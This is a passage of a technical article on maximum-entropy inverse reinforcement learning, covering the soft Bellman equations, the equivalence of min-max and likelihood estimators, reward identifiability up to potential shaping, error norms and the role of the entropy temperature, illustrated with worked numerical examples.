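# How accurately maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from finite data, and what the error costs the resulting policy

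## What does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning estimate?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what a decision maker wants to achieve from a record of their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation and action, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour with a high total score. A reward function for chess is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Writing one for clearing a table or choosing a pleasant route home is much harder, and it is often easier to collect examples of people doing the task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They also describe what is, to their knowledge, its largest published application, a model of route preferences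 in Google Maps with 360 million parameters, based on 110 million recorded trips.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adds the assumption that the demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's long-run value. Better actions are more likely, but every action has a nonzero probability. Inferring the demonstrator's motives then means estimating the parameters of a statistical model, so one can ask how far the estimate is from the truth after a given number of observations.

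### States, actions and a linear reward

The setting is a Markov decision process. At step t the demonstrator is in a state s_t and picks an action a_t, and the environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). On a road network the state could be the current stretch of road and the action the next turn. The dynamics are deterministic if every action in every state has exactly one possible outcome. A policy π specifies the probability π_t(a | s) of each action in each state. A trajectory, or demonstration, is one recorded sequence τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T) of T steps, and its probability under a policy is a product of choices and chance:

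P(τ) = P(s_1) · ∏_t π_t(a_t | s_t) · ∏_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The learner has n such trajectories, assumed independent for now, and knows the transition probabilities but not the reward. The reward is usually simplified to a linear function, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of d measurable features and θ, the reward parameter, holds one weight for each. For a driver, the features could be miles of motorway and number of left turns. The total reward of a trajectory τ is θ·φ(τ), where φ(τ), the feature return, is the sum of the feature vectors over its steps. The mean of φ(τ) under a policy π is that policy's feature expectation, φ(π). B_φ is the largest possible length of the summed feature vector over the remaining steps of a trajectory, and B_θ is the largest length that the learner allows for θ. Both are assumed finite.

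Because the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected reward is θ·φ(π). Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng pointed out in 2004 that if the learner's policy has the same feature expectation as the demonstrator's, the two earn the same expected reward, whatever θ is. Matching features is therefore enough for imitation, but it doesn't determine the reward or even the policy. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal and that many policies produce the same feature counts, and they proposed a rule for choosing among those policies.

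### The 2008 model

Suppose first that the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, so that a trajectory is just a sequence of choices. Write φ̂ for the average feature return of the n demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories have φ̂ as their mean feature return. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning selects the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which is largest when all trajectories are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The principle comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, and its rationale is that any other choice would build in a preference that the data don't support.

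The calculation is short. Attach a vector of multipliers η to the requirement that the features match and a single multiplier ν to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one:

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + η·(Σ P(τ) φ(τ) − φ̂) + ν (Σ P(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + η·φ(τ) + ν = 0, hence

P(τ) = exp(η·φ(τ)) / Z(η), with Z(η) = Σ exp(η·φ(τ)).

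Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this is the only maximum. The multipliers η act as reward weights. The 2008 model sets θ = η, which makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(θ·φ(τ)). A more general form sets η = θ/β, where the entropy temperature β controls how random the demonstrator's behaviour is. Two trajectories with equal reward are then equally likely, and each additional β of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7.

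Finite weights exist only if φ̂ lies strictly inside the range of averages that some distribution over trajectories could produce. In a small sample, φ̂ can lie on the edge of that range, for example because every demonstrator happened to make the same choice, and the weights then grow without bound.

Fitting the same model by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the θ under which the recorded trajectories are most probable, leads to the same place. The average log-probability of the data is

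θ·φ̂/β − log Z(θ/β),

and its gradient in θ is (φ̂ − E_θ[φ(τ)])/β, the gap between the demonstrator's average features and the model's. The gradient vanishes exactly when the features match. The second derivative is minus the covariance matrix of φ(τ) divided by β², so the function is concave and a climb uphill cannot end at a false peak. The data enter only through φ̂: however long the recordings, all that the estimate uses is d averages.

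### Random transitions

If the environment is random, a trajectory depends on both the demonstrator's actions and chance, and the argument above does not separate the two. As an approximation, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(θ·φ(τ)) by the transition probabilities along the path and normalised with a single constant, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the expected exponentiated reward of the paths that begin with it.

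That policy treats random outcomes as if the demonstrator could choose them. For example, suppose β = 1 and the demonstrator chooses between a safe option with a reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 2. Under the 2008 approximation, the safe option has weight e² ≈ 7.4 and the gamble has weight (e⁴ + e⁰)/2 ≈ 27.8, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 79% of the time. A demonstrator who split evenly between the two would look averse to gambling, and the fitted weights would be wrong even with unlimited data. This error doesn't arise on a road map where a left turn always leads left, so the approximation could work well for the taxi routes that the paper modelled.

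The repair came two years later. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the quantity to maximise. Their causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions up to that moment:

Ent(π) = −E[Σ_t log π_t(a_t | s_t)].

The conditioning excludes future states, since a person choosing an action cannot yet know them. The transition probabilities are fixed, so the problem is to maximise Ent(π) over policies whose feature expectation equals φ̂. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), extends the principle to games with several players and describes the resulting algorithms as relaxations of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for optimal decisions.

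### The soft Bellman equations

Attach multipliers θ/β to the feature constraint as before and multiply through by β. For a given θ, the policy has to maximise

θ·φ(π) + β·Ent(π),

expected reward plus β times entropy. The maximiser is the soft-optimal policy for θ, and one can find it by working backwards from the last step. Consider a single decision in which action a has value Q(a), and let

V = β log Σ_a exp(Q(a)/β) and π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/β).

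For any other way p of mixing the actions, substituting log π(a) = (Q(a) − V)/β shows that

Σ_a p(a) Q(a) − β Σ_a p(a) log p(a) = V − β · KL(p, π).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/π), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only if they coincide. So π is the one best mixture and V is the value it attains. Applying this at step T, then at T − 1, and so on back to the start gives the soft Bellman equations:

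Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}(s'),

V_t(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)/β), with V_{T+1} = 0,

π_t(a | s) = exp((Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))/β).

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares soft value iteration with ordinary value iteration, the textbook method for solving a decision process. The soft version replaces the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp, which acts as a "soft" maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 0, the soft maximum is 1.313 at temperature β = 1 and 1.000 at β = 0.1. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one.

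In the gambling example, the 2010 model averages the soft values of the two outcomes before exponentiating. Both options therefore get Q = 2, and the policy chooses each with equal probability. The 2008 approximation instead takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The two differ only in this order of operations, so they agree when each action has a single outcome.

A small road map from the 2008 paper shows what the soft value adds. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. An older kind of model, in which the driver weighs each turn by the value of the best route beyond it, puts half the drivers on the separate route and a quarter on each of the others. The maximum-entropy distribution puts a third on each, and the soft Bellman equations give the same result. At β = 1, the junction at the end of the shared stretch has a soft value log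 2 higher than that of a single route. Drivers are therefore twice as likely to take the shared stretch as the separate route, and they split equally between the two routes after the junction.

Economists derived the same formulas from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, as Rawat and Rust explain, people optimise exactly but respond to private shocks that the observer cannot see. If the shocks enter additively and follow an extreme value distribution, the observed choices follow a softmax of long-run values. Under this interpretation, β reflects how much the analyst fails to observe rather than erratic behaviour by the demonstrator. The estimation problem is the same under either interpretation. It is less clear whether the entropy term should count towards the demonstrator's welfare, and the answer affects which notion of lost value is relevant.

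### Two estimators

J(θ) is the optimal soft value, the average of V_1(s_1) over starting states, and π_θ is the soft-optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares two ways of choosing θ from data.

The min-max estimator is the causal-entropy method of 2010 in the form of a game. For a candidate θ, an inner maximisation finds the policy that beats the demonstrations by the widest margin, counting entropy, and an outer minimisation picks the θ for which that margin is smallest. Solving the inner problem leaves the loss

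L_MM(θ) = J(θ) − θ·φ̂.

Its gradient is φ(π_θ) − φ̂, so the minimum again matches features, unless the bound B_θ gets in the way.

The likelihood estimator picks the θ under which the recorded actions are most probable given the states in which the demonstrator took them:

L_ML(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log π_θ,t(a_t | s_t),

where i runs over the n trajectories. Under the path model of 2008 these were the same estimator. To see whether they still are, put the soft Bellman equations into the second loss. For one step,

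−β log π_θ,t(a_t | s_t) = V_t(s_t) − θ·φ(s_t, a_t) − E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t].

Add and subtract V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) and sum over the trajectory. Most of the V terms cancel in pairs, leaving

−β Σ_t log π_θ,t(a_t | s_t) = J(θ) − θ·φ(τ) + Σ_t δ_t.

The left side is β times the likelihood loss of the trajectory, and the first two terms on the right are its min-max loss. Each δ_t is the soft value of the state reached minus its expected value, with the starting state included. These differences come only from chance and have mean zero given the preceding state and action.

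The equivalence theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour follows almost directly. With unlimited data, the δ terms average to zero, so L_MM = β·L_ML and the two estimators agree. With finite data, they still agree if the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, because every δ_t is then zero. If transitions are random, the average of the δ terms is usually nonzero and depends on θ, so the two losses have different minima. The difference shrinks as n grows.

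With unlimited data, both losses measure, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories to the one that π_θ generates. So even when the demonstrator does not fit the model, these methods estimate the parameter whose soft-optimal behaviour is closest to the demonstrator's by that measure. If some reward in the class generates the demonstrator's behaviour exactly (the well-specified case), the true parameter minimizes the divergence, as does any other parameter that induces the same behaviour.

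L_MM is a maximum of functions that are linear in θ, one for each policy, so it is convex and any local minimum is a global one. The likelihood loss, however, can be non-convex when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states x and y, two actions and β = 1. Every trajectory starts in x. The first action leads to y for certain, while the second leads to x or y with equal probability. Only the second step gives a reward. In that step, the first action gives θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y, and the second action gives zero. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the demonstrator took the second action, landed in y and then took the first action. The table gives their values for the likelihood loss and, for comparison, the min-max loss on the same trajectory.

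| (θ_x, θ_y) | Likelihood loss | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.346 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.643 | 0.275 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 0.426 |

The likelihood loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex. If only the starting state is random, the likelihood loss stays convex and equals β⁻¹ times a min-max loss in which the observed starting states replace the true distribution.

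*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that for linear rewards the likelihood problem is the dual of the maximum-entropy problem, and concludes that it is concave, which is the favourable case for maximisation. This result does not contradict the point above, because the paper defines the likelihood as an expectation under the demonstrator's true policy. That is the unlimited-data case, in which the two losses coincide. The "finite-time" guarantee bounds the number of optimisation steps the algorithm needs to come near a stationary point, on the order of 1/ε² for accuracy ε. It does not concern the number of demonstrations needed to recover an accurate reward.

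The likelihood estimator may still be useful even though its loss is non-convex. It takes the visited states as given, so random transitions do not add noise to its loss through φ̂. Ziebart and colleagues had noted by 2008, in a footnote, that removing the variance the environment contributes to the feature averages can make better use of finite data, but makes the likelihood non-convex.

### An example with two actions

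The smallest case that shows how the estimate behaves has one state, one step and two actions. The first action has reward θ and the second has reward 0, so there is a single feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and B_φ = 1. The soft value is V = β log(1 + exp(θ/β)), and the soft-optimal policy takes the first action with probability

p = exp((θ − V)/β) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ/β)).

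With θ = 1 and β = 1, p is 0.731. Solving for the reward gives θ = β log(p/(1 − p)), the temperature times the log-odds of the first action.

Now suppose that the demonstrator has chosen n times and took the first action in a fraction p̂ of the cases. The average feature φ̂ is just p̂, and the min-max loss is

L_MM(θ) = β log(1 + exp(θ/β)) − θ p̂.

Its derivative is 1/(1 + exp(−θ/β)) − p̂, which is zero at

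θ̂ = β log(p̂/(1 − p̂)).

The likelihood loss is −p̂ log p − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p), which simplifies to L_MM(θ)/β. The two estimators agree because the transitions here are deterministic.

If 73 of 100 choices go to the first action, θ̂ is 0.995, very close to the true value of 1. If 78 do, θ̂ is 1.266. With only ten choices, there is about a 4% chance that all ten go to the first action, which makes θ̂ infinite. This is the edge case from the derivation of the 2008 model, and the practical reason for the limit B_θ. The fraction p̂ determines only the ratio θ/β. A demonstrator with θ = 2 and β = 2 would behave identically, so β has to come from outside the data or be set by convention.

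### Finite-sample guarantees in Ziebart's papers

Ziebart and colleagues do address finite samples in 2008, in a few sentences. They observe that a standard argument bounds the error in the feature averages, and that the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Written out, if each component of φ(τ) stays within an interval of width F, Hoeffding's inequality (a general bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean) and a sum over the d features show that with probability at least 1 − δ every component of φ̂ lies within

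ε = F √(log(2d/δ) / (2n))

of the demonstrator's true feature expectation. This is a statement about φ̂. It passes easily to the value of the fitted policy: if that policy matches φ̂, its expected reward differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the true weights. The paper does not carry it over to θ̂.

A theorem in the 2010 paper shows that, among all policies consistent with the given feature expectations, the one with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log-loss. That is, it predicts the demonstrator's actions as well as possible against the least favourable demonstrator. The theorem assumes the feature expectations are exact and does not involve n, so it does not bound the error from a finite sample. On small samples, Ziebart and colleagues say only that one can treat the uncertainty rigorously by extending earlier work by Miroslav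 Dudík and Robert Schapire, which leads to a penalty on large weights. In their helicopter experiment, they learned from five noisy recordings of 100 steps each and described the model as guaranteed to match demonstrated performance in expectation. The model matches the average of those five recordings, which could differ noticeably from the demonstrator's long-run average. The abstract of Ziebart's thesis opens with the difficulty of predicting behaviour from few examples, and it names the same two guarantees, performance through feature matching and minimal worst-case log-loss.

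The two-action example shows that a bound on features can translate into a much looser bound on rewards. With 100 choices and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality keeps p̂ within 0.136 of 0.731, or between 0.595 and 0.867. Taking the log-odds of these endpoints gives estimates of θ from 0.39 to 1.87. The interval extends further above the true value of 1 than below it because the log-odds curve steepens as p̂ approaches 1. For the same reason, a demonstrator with a stronger preference would give a wider interval from the same number of choices.

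## What counts as an error in a recovered reward?

In the two-action example, the error of an estimate is |θ̂ − θ|, because the model fixes the reward of the second action at zero. Without that convention, the error has no clear meaning, because only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice probabilities. A demonstrator with rewards of 101 and 100 chooses exactly like one with rewards of 1 and 0. If the true rewards were (1, 0), an estimate of (101, 100) would be off by 100 in each entry, and the mistake could not be detected with any amount of data. With several states, many rewards that differ by more than an added constant also produce the same choice probabilities.

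### All the rewards that produce one policy

The derivation is simplest in a decision process with no last step, in which the demonstrator discounts reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per step. The soft Bellman equations then lose their time index, and the first becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s') | s, a].

The formulas for V and π are otherwise unchanged. Suppose that π is the soft-optimal policy for some reward r, so that β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting for Q gives

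β log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s') | s, a] − V(s).

Solving for r shows that every reward that produces π has the form

r_f(s, a) = f(s) + β log π(a | s) − γ E[f(s') | s, a],

where f is the soft value function V that belongs to that reward.

Conversely, π is the soft-optimal policy for r_f for any bounded function f of the state. To see this, substitute V = f into the Bellman equations for r_f. Then Q(s, a) = f(s) + β log π(a | s), and the soft maximum over actions is f(s) + β log Σ_a π(a | s) = f(s), so f is a solution. It is the only one, because changing V by at most c changes the right-hand side by at most γc, so any two solutions must be equal. The soft-optimal policy is therefore exp((Q − f)/β) = π. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) fully characterised this set of rewards for a given environment in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues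 (2025) state it in the form used here in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

Any two rewards in the set differ by a term f(s) − γ E[f(s') | s, a]. This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The term adds f at the current state and subtracts the discounted expected f at the next state, so in the expected discounted sum along a path, everything cancels except f at the start. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same result holds for finite-horizon problems without discounting (γ = 1), where f may differ from step to step and is zero after the last step.

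With S states and A actions, a reward has SA entries, but a policy has only S(A − 1) free probabilities. The policy therefore leaves S dimensions of the reward undetermined, one for each state's value of f. With two actions, this is half of the reward's dimensions, and collecting more demonstrations does not reduce it.

The ambiguity would be worse without the entropy term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that recovery up to potential shaping results from this term and can fail under other regularisers or safety constraints. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, so log π is finite and, once f is given, determines each action's reward relative to the others. If the demonstrator never takes some action, that action's reward could be slightly or far too low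 for it to be chosen.

### Two distant rewards with the same policy

Consider two states, x and y, and two actions. From either state, the first action leads to x and the second leads to y. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The shaped reward in the table is the plain reward plus the shaping term for f(x) = 0 and f(y) = −10.

| State and action | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| x, first action | 1 | 1 |
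| x, second action | 0 | 9 |
| y, first action | 1 | −9 |
| y, second action | 0 | −1 |

In both states, the first action's reward is 1 higher than the second's under the plain reward and 8 lower under the shaped reward. Yet both rewards produce the same policy, which takes the first action with probability 0.731 in each state. The policies match because the shaped reward gives y a lower soft value than x, 3.13 against 13.13. Discounted by one step, that difference is 9, which more than offsets the first action's immediate disadvantage of 8 and leaves it ahead by 1. Someone who read the entries of the shaped reward as preferences between actions would get the demonstrator's preference backwards. The largest difference between the two columns is 10, and setting f(y) = −1,000 would make it 1,000.

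Other kinds of data would distinguish the two rewards. If the task ended at a known step and the reward stayed the same throughout, the last choice would depend only on the immediate reward. The first action would then still have a probability of 0.731 under the plain reward, but less than 0.001 under the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which such finite tasks determine the reward, and show that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover it up to a constant.

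### Linear rewards and the curvature matrix

One way to get a usable error is to limit the rewards to a linear class θ·φ that contains no shaping terms. The curvature matrix H(θ), the second derivative of the optimal soft value J(θ), can be used to test whether a class meets this condition. Each direction ξ in weight space defines a reward ξ·φ, considered here without entropy. Its advantage A_{t,ξ}(s, a) is the expected total of ξ·φ after taking action a in state s at step t, minus the expected total after drawing the action from π_θ. Differentiating the soft Bellman equations shows that moving θ in the direction ξ changes β log π_{θ,t}(a | s) at the rate A_{t,ξ}(s, a).

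The gradient of J is the feature expectation φ(π_θ). Its derivative along ξ is the mean of φ(τ) times the rate of change of the trajectory's log-probability, which is (1/β) Σ_t A_{t,ξ}. The return ξ·φ(τ) is a constant plus the same advantages plus terms that come only from chance. Each advantage has mean zero given the state, so all the cross-products average out and only the squares remain:

ξ·H(θ)ξ = (1/β) Σ_t E[A_{t,ξ}(s_t, a_t)²].

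In the one-step, two-action example, the advantages are 1 − p and −p, so the curvature is p(1 − p)/β, which is 0.197 when θ = β = 1.

The formula also explains why the null space of H(θ), the set of directions with zero curvature, is the same at every θ, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in their paper on fast rates. Zero curvature along ξ means that the advantage of ξ·φ is zero at every state and action that π_θ can reach, so ξ·φ(s, a) equals the value of s minus the expected value of the next state, which is a shaping term. Conversely, a shaping term has zero advantage under every policy, because the expected total from a state s is f(s) whatever actions follow. Whether ξ·φ is a shaping term depends on the features and the environment, not on θ. The reachable states don't depend on θ either, because every soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability.

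So checking the curvature at one value of θ is enough. If it is positive in all directions there, it is positive everywhere, and different weights always produce different behaviour. Its size can still vary a lot. In the two-action example, it falls from 0.197 at θ = 1 to 0.0066 at θ = 5, where the demonstrator takes the first action more than 99% of the time and each choice gives little information about θ.

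If the null space contains nonzero vectors, one can treat two weight vectors as the same whenever their difference lies in it. Suppose the two-action example had a second feature, equal to 1 for both actions. Its weight would add the same constant to both rewards, the curvature in its direction would be zero, and only the error in the first weight would count. In general, one can represent each class of equivalent weight vectors by the member perpendicular to the null space. Fixing the second action's reward at zero also picked one member of each class.

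A positive curvature matrix does not guarantee that the fitted reward is the true one. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example has the shaped reward, while the analyst's only feature is an indicator of the first action. With unlimited data, the fit gives θ = 1, which is the plain reward. The problem is well-specified and the error in θ̂ shrinks to zero, but the recovered reward is still wrong by up to 10 because the analyst's choice of features led the fit to the wrong member of the set.

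### The least-squares representative

Belomestny and colleagues keep the whole set of compatible rewards and select one member, the least-squares representative. This is the compatible reward r_f with the smallest ‖r_f‖_ρ, where ‖g‖_ρ is the root mean square of g under ρ, the demonstrator's long-run distribution of states and actions.

There is exactly one such reward. Averaging over next states cannot increase a mean square, and in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the root mean square of E[f(s') | s, a] is at most ‖f‖_ρ. It follows that

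‖f(s) − γ E[f(s') | s, a]‖_ρ ≥ (1 − γ) ‖f‖_ρ.

The shaping term is zero only when f is zero, so the least-squares problem is strictly convex in f. The representative is β log π minus its orthogonal projection onto the space of shaping terms.

In the two-state example, the demonstrator spends 73.1% of the time in x. The least-squares reward is 0.28 and −0.27 for the two actions in x and −0.21 and −0.77 in y, which matches neither the plain reward nor the shaped one. The first action's reward is only 0.55 higher than the second's, and the other 0.45 of its advantage comes from the higher value of x. If the plain reward is the true one, an estimator that converges to the least-squares reward will still be off by 1.21 in one entry, however much data it has. Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects a canonical representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity. Their bounds on estimating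 that representative from data therefore apply to the distance from a reward chosen by convention, which may not be the true one.

Another convention is to use the centroid, or average member, of a bounded part of the set, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They use only part of the set because the whole is unbounded and has no average. They also show that the obvious way to bound it, giving equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, makes some policies more probable than others before any data arrive.

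### The distance between sets of rewards

A learner can also estimate the whole set of compatible rewards instead of choosing one. The usual measure of error is then the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

For soft-optimal demonstrators with known transition probabilities, the Hausdorff distance between reward sets adds little. The sets for the true and estimated policies contain the same shaping terms and differ only by the shift β(log π̂ − log π), so they are parallel, and every reward in one set is equally far from the other set. If ‖·‖_ρ measures the distance between rewards, the Hausdorff distance equals the distance between the two least-squares representatives.

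Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a harder version, in which the transition probabilities are unknown and distance means the largest difference in any entry. They prove that to bring the sets within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, any algorithm needs, on the hardest problems, an expected number of samples of order at least

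(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S),

where H is the horizon, the number of steps per episode. Halving ε quadruples the requirement, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. Sampling all states, actions and steps equally often achieves the bound up to logarithmic factors.

It would be a mistake to read this as a lower bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrator in this work is optimal instead of soft-optimal, and the compatible rewards have the form

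r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s') | s, a] − c_h(s, a),

where h is the step and c_h is any nonnegative penalty on actions that the demonstrator never takes (and zero on the others). The shaping terms are the same as before, but the precise term β log π has given way to an arbitrary penalty. All that matters about the policy is which actions it uses, so the frequencies that drive maximum-entropy estimation are irrelevant. The main proof even assumes that the learner already knows the policy, and the entire cost comes from learning the transition probabilities. In one of its hard cases, a single action has a slightly higher chance of reaching a good state, and the learner has to find out which.

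The learner also has a generative model, so it can sample the next state and the demonstrator's action at any state and step. A learner with only recorded trajectories can't do this. If a trajectory visits some state with probability 0.0001, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 trajectories visits it, and the data contain no direct evidence about the demonstrator's choices there. Metelli and colleagues say that controlling the largest-entry error is no longer viable with trajectories alone. They also leave open how accuracy for the set relates to accuracy for a single reward chosen by a criterion such as maximum entropy.

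Restricting the set of compatible rewards to those that depend only on the state can turn a small estimation error into a large reward error. In one of their examples, the demonstrator chooses an action that reaches a good state with probability ½ + ε/4 over one that reaches it with probability ½. If the first probability is estimated as ½ − ε/4, the same choice implies that the "good" state is no better than the alternative. The nearest compatible reward is then 1 away from the true reward, which is 1 in the good state and −1 in the other, however small ε is. Without the restriction, the set would change only slightly.

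### Four ways to measure the distance

The size of the error depends on the norm, whichever reward or class of rewards we compare with. The table applies four norms to the plain and shaped rewards of the two-state example, with one weight for each state-action pair.

| Norm | Distance between plain and shaped reward | What a small error controls |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-entry | 10 | The value of every policy from every state |
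| Euclidean | 13.5 | The value of every policy, if features are bounded |
| Demonstrator-weighted | 6.0 | Average reward error where the demonstrator goes |
| Curvature-weighted | 0 | The soft-optimal behaviour in this environment |

The largest-entry norm permits the strongest conclusions. If no entry of the recovered reward is wrong by more than ε, the value of any policy over H steps changes by at most Hε. A policy that is optimal for the recovered reward then loses at most 2Hε under the true reward, because the recovered reward may overstate that policy's value by up to Hε and understate the best policy's value by the same amount. For trajectory data, Metelli and colleagues suggest a weaker measure, the average error under whichever policy makes that average largest. This measure ignores states that no policy can reach with appreciable probability.

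The Euclidean norm of θ̂ − θ also bounds the error in every policy's expected reward, since |(θ̂ − θ)·φ(π)| ≤ B_φ ‖θ̂ − θ‖. However, the norm depends on the units of the features. Recording distance in kilometres instead of miles changes the weight on distance, and so changes the apparent size of the error. The Euclidean error can also be much harder to control than the error in the fit to behaviour. If λ* is the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix at the best-fitting parameter, the squared Euclidean error can be as large as 1/λ* times the squared curvature-weighted error.

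The squared curvature-weighted error is (θ̂ − θ)·H(θ)(θ̂ − θ). It does not depend on a feature's units, because doubling the feature halves its weight and quadruples its curvature. Expanding J to second order shows that half of this error is approximately β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectories of the two soft-optimal policies. In the two-action example with θ = 1 and θ̂ = 1.266, half the squared error is 0.0069 and the divergence is 0.0066. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error and the divergence agree up to constant factors once n is large enough. β times the divergence is also the soft regret, so the norm is well suited to measuring imitation in the original environment. It is poorly suited to inferring the demonstrator's motives, since it can barely distinguish different rewards that produce similar behavior. For example, estimates of θ =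 5 and θ = 6 are nearly the same in this norm because both give the first action a probability above 99%.

The demonstrator-weighted norm, ‖r̂ − r‖_ρ, is the root mean square error over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. The table shows that shaping changes this norm, so one has to apply it to representatives. A small norm also doesn't guarantee a small error for a policy that goes elsewhere. If C is the largest ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the demonstrator's for any state-action pair, the new policy's average error can be up to √C times the norm. A policy that spends a tenth of its time on something the demonstrator does once in 100,000 steps has C = 10,000, which multiplies the bound by 100.

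The two weighted norms are related through the error in β log π. Since A_{t,ξ} is the rate of change of β log π, the squared curvature-weighted error is, to first order, the mean squared error in β log π along the demonstrator's trajectories, summed over steps and divided by β. Removing the shaping part is an orthogonal projection, which can't lengthen a vector, so the demonstrator-weighted error in the least-squares reward is never larger than the demonstrator-weighted error in β log π. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and ρ, an accurate estimate of the policy's log-probabilities is therefore enough for an accurate least-squares reward.

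## How does the entropy temperature change the error?

The entropy temperature β affects the recovered reward in three ways. It sets the scale of the reward, so an analyst who assumes the wrong β gets every weight wrong by the same factor. If the demonstrator's true β is high, behaviour is close to random, and sampling noise hides the differences in reward. If the true β is low, the demonstrator hardly ever takes the worse actions, and the data may contain no examples of them. More demonstrations reduce the last two errors, although at very different rates, but don't correct the scale error.

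### A wrong temperature rescales the reward

Multiplying θ and β by the same positive number c does not change the policy. At the last step, Q_T = θ·φ scales by c, and so does V_T = β log Σ exp(Q_T/β), because Q_T/β stays the same. Working backwards from there, we find that every Q_t and V_t also scales by c, so the ratios Q_t/β and V_t/β that determine the policy stay the same. As in the two-action example, the demonstrator's choices therefore determine only θ/β.

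Suppose the true temperature is β and the analyst assumes β′. The min-max loss at (cθ, cβ) is c times the loss at (θ, β), so the fitted weights are β′/β times those fitted with the true temperature, unless the bound B_θ binds. In the two-action example with θ = 1 and β = 1, the estimate converges to 2 if the analyst assumes β′ = 2. After 1,000 choices its standard error is about 0.14, so the true value is about seven standard errors away and a conventional confidence interval would almost certainly exclude it.

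Reporting the whole set of compatible rewards does not avoid the problem. Belomestny and colleagues assume the temperature β is known, and their compatible rewards are β log π plus a shaping term. If the analyst uses a different temperature β′, the resulting set excludes the true reward unless (β′ − β) log π is itself a shaping term, which requires the demonstrator to choose actions uniformly at random.

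The scale of the recovered reward doesn't matter for a policy that simply maximises it, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how policies rank by expected reward. The scale does matter when someone trains a policy with a different entropy weight, or adds the recovered reward to a penalty in other units. For example, with a recovered reward of 2 and an entropy weight of 1, the new policy takes the first action 88% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 73%.

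Knowing one action's reward is enough to fix the unit of reward. If the second action had a known reward c, the log-odds of choosing the first action would be (θ − c)/β. Choices at two different values of c would then determine both θ and β.

### The error is smallest at an intermediate temperature

Assume from here on that the analyst knows β. The estimate in the two-action example is θ̂ = β log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), and the observed fraction p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/n. The slope of the log-odds at p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so for large n the standard error of θ̂ is

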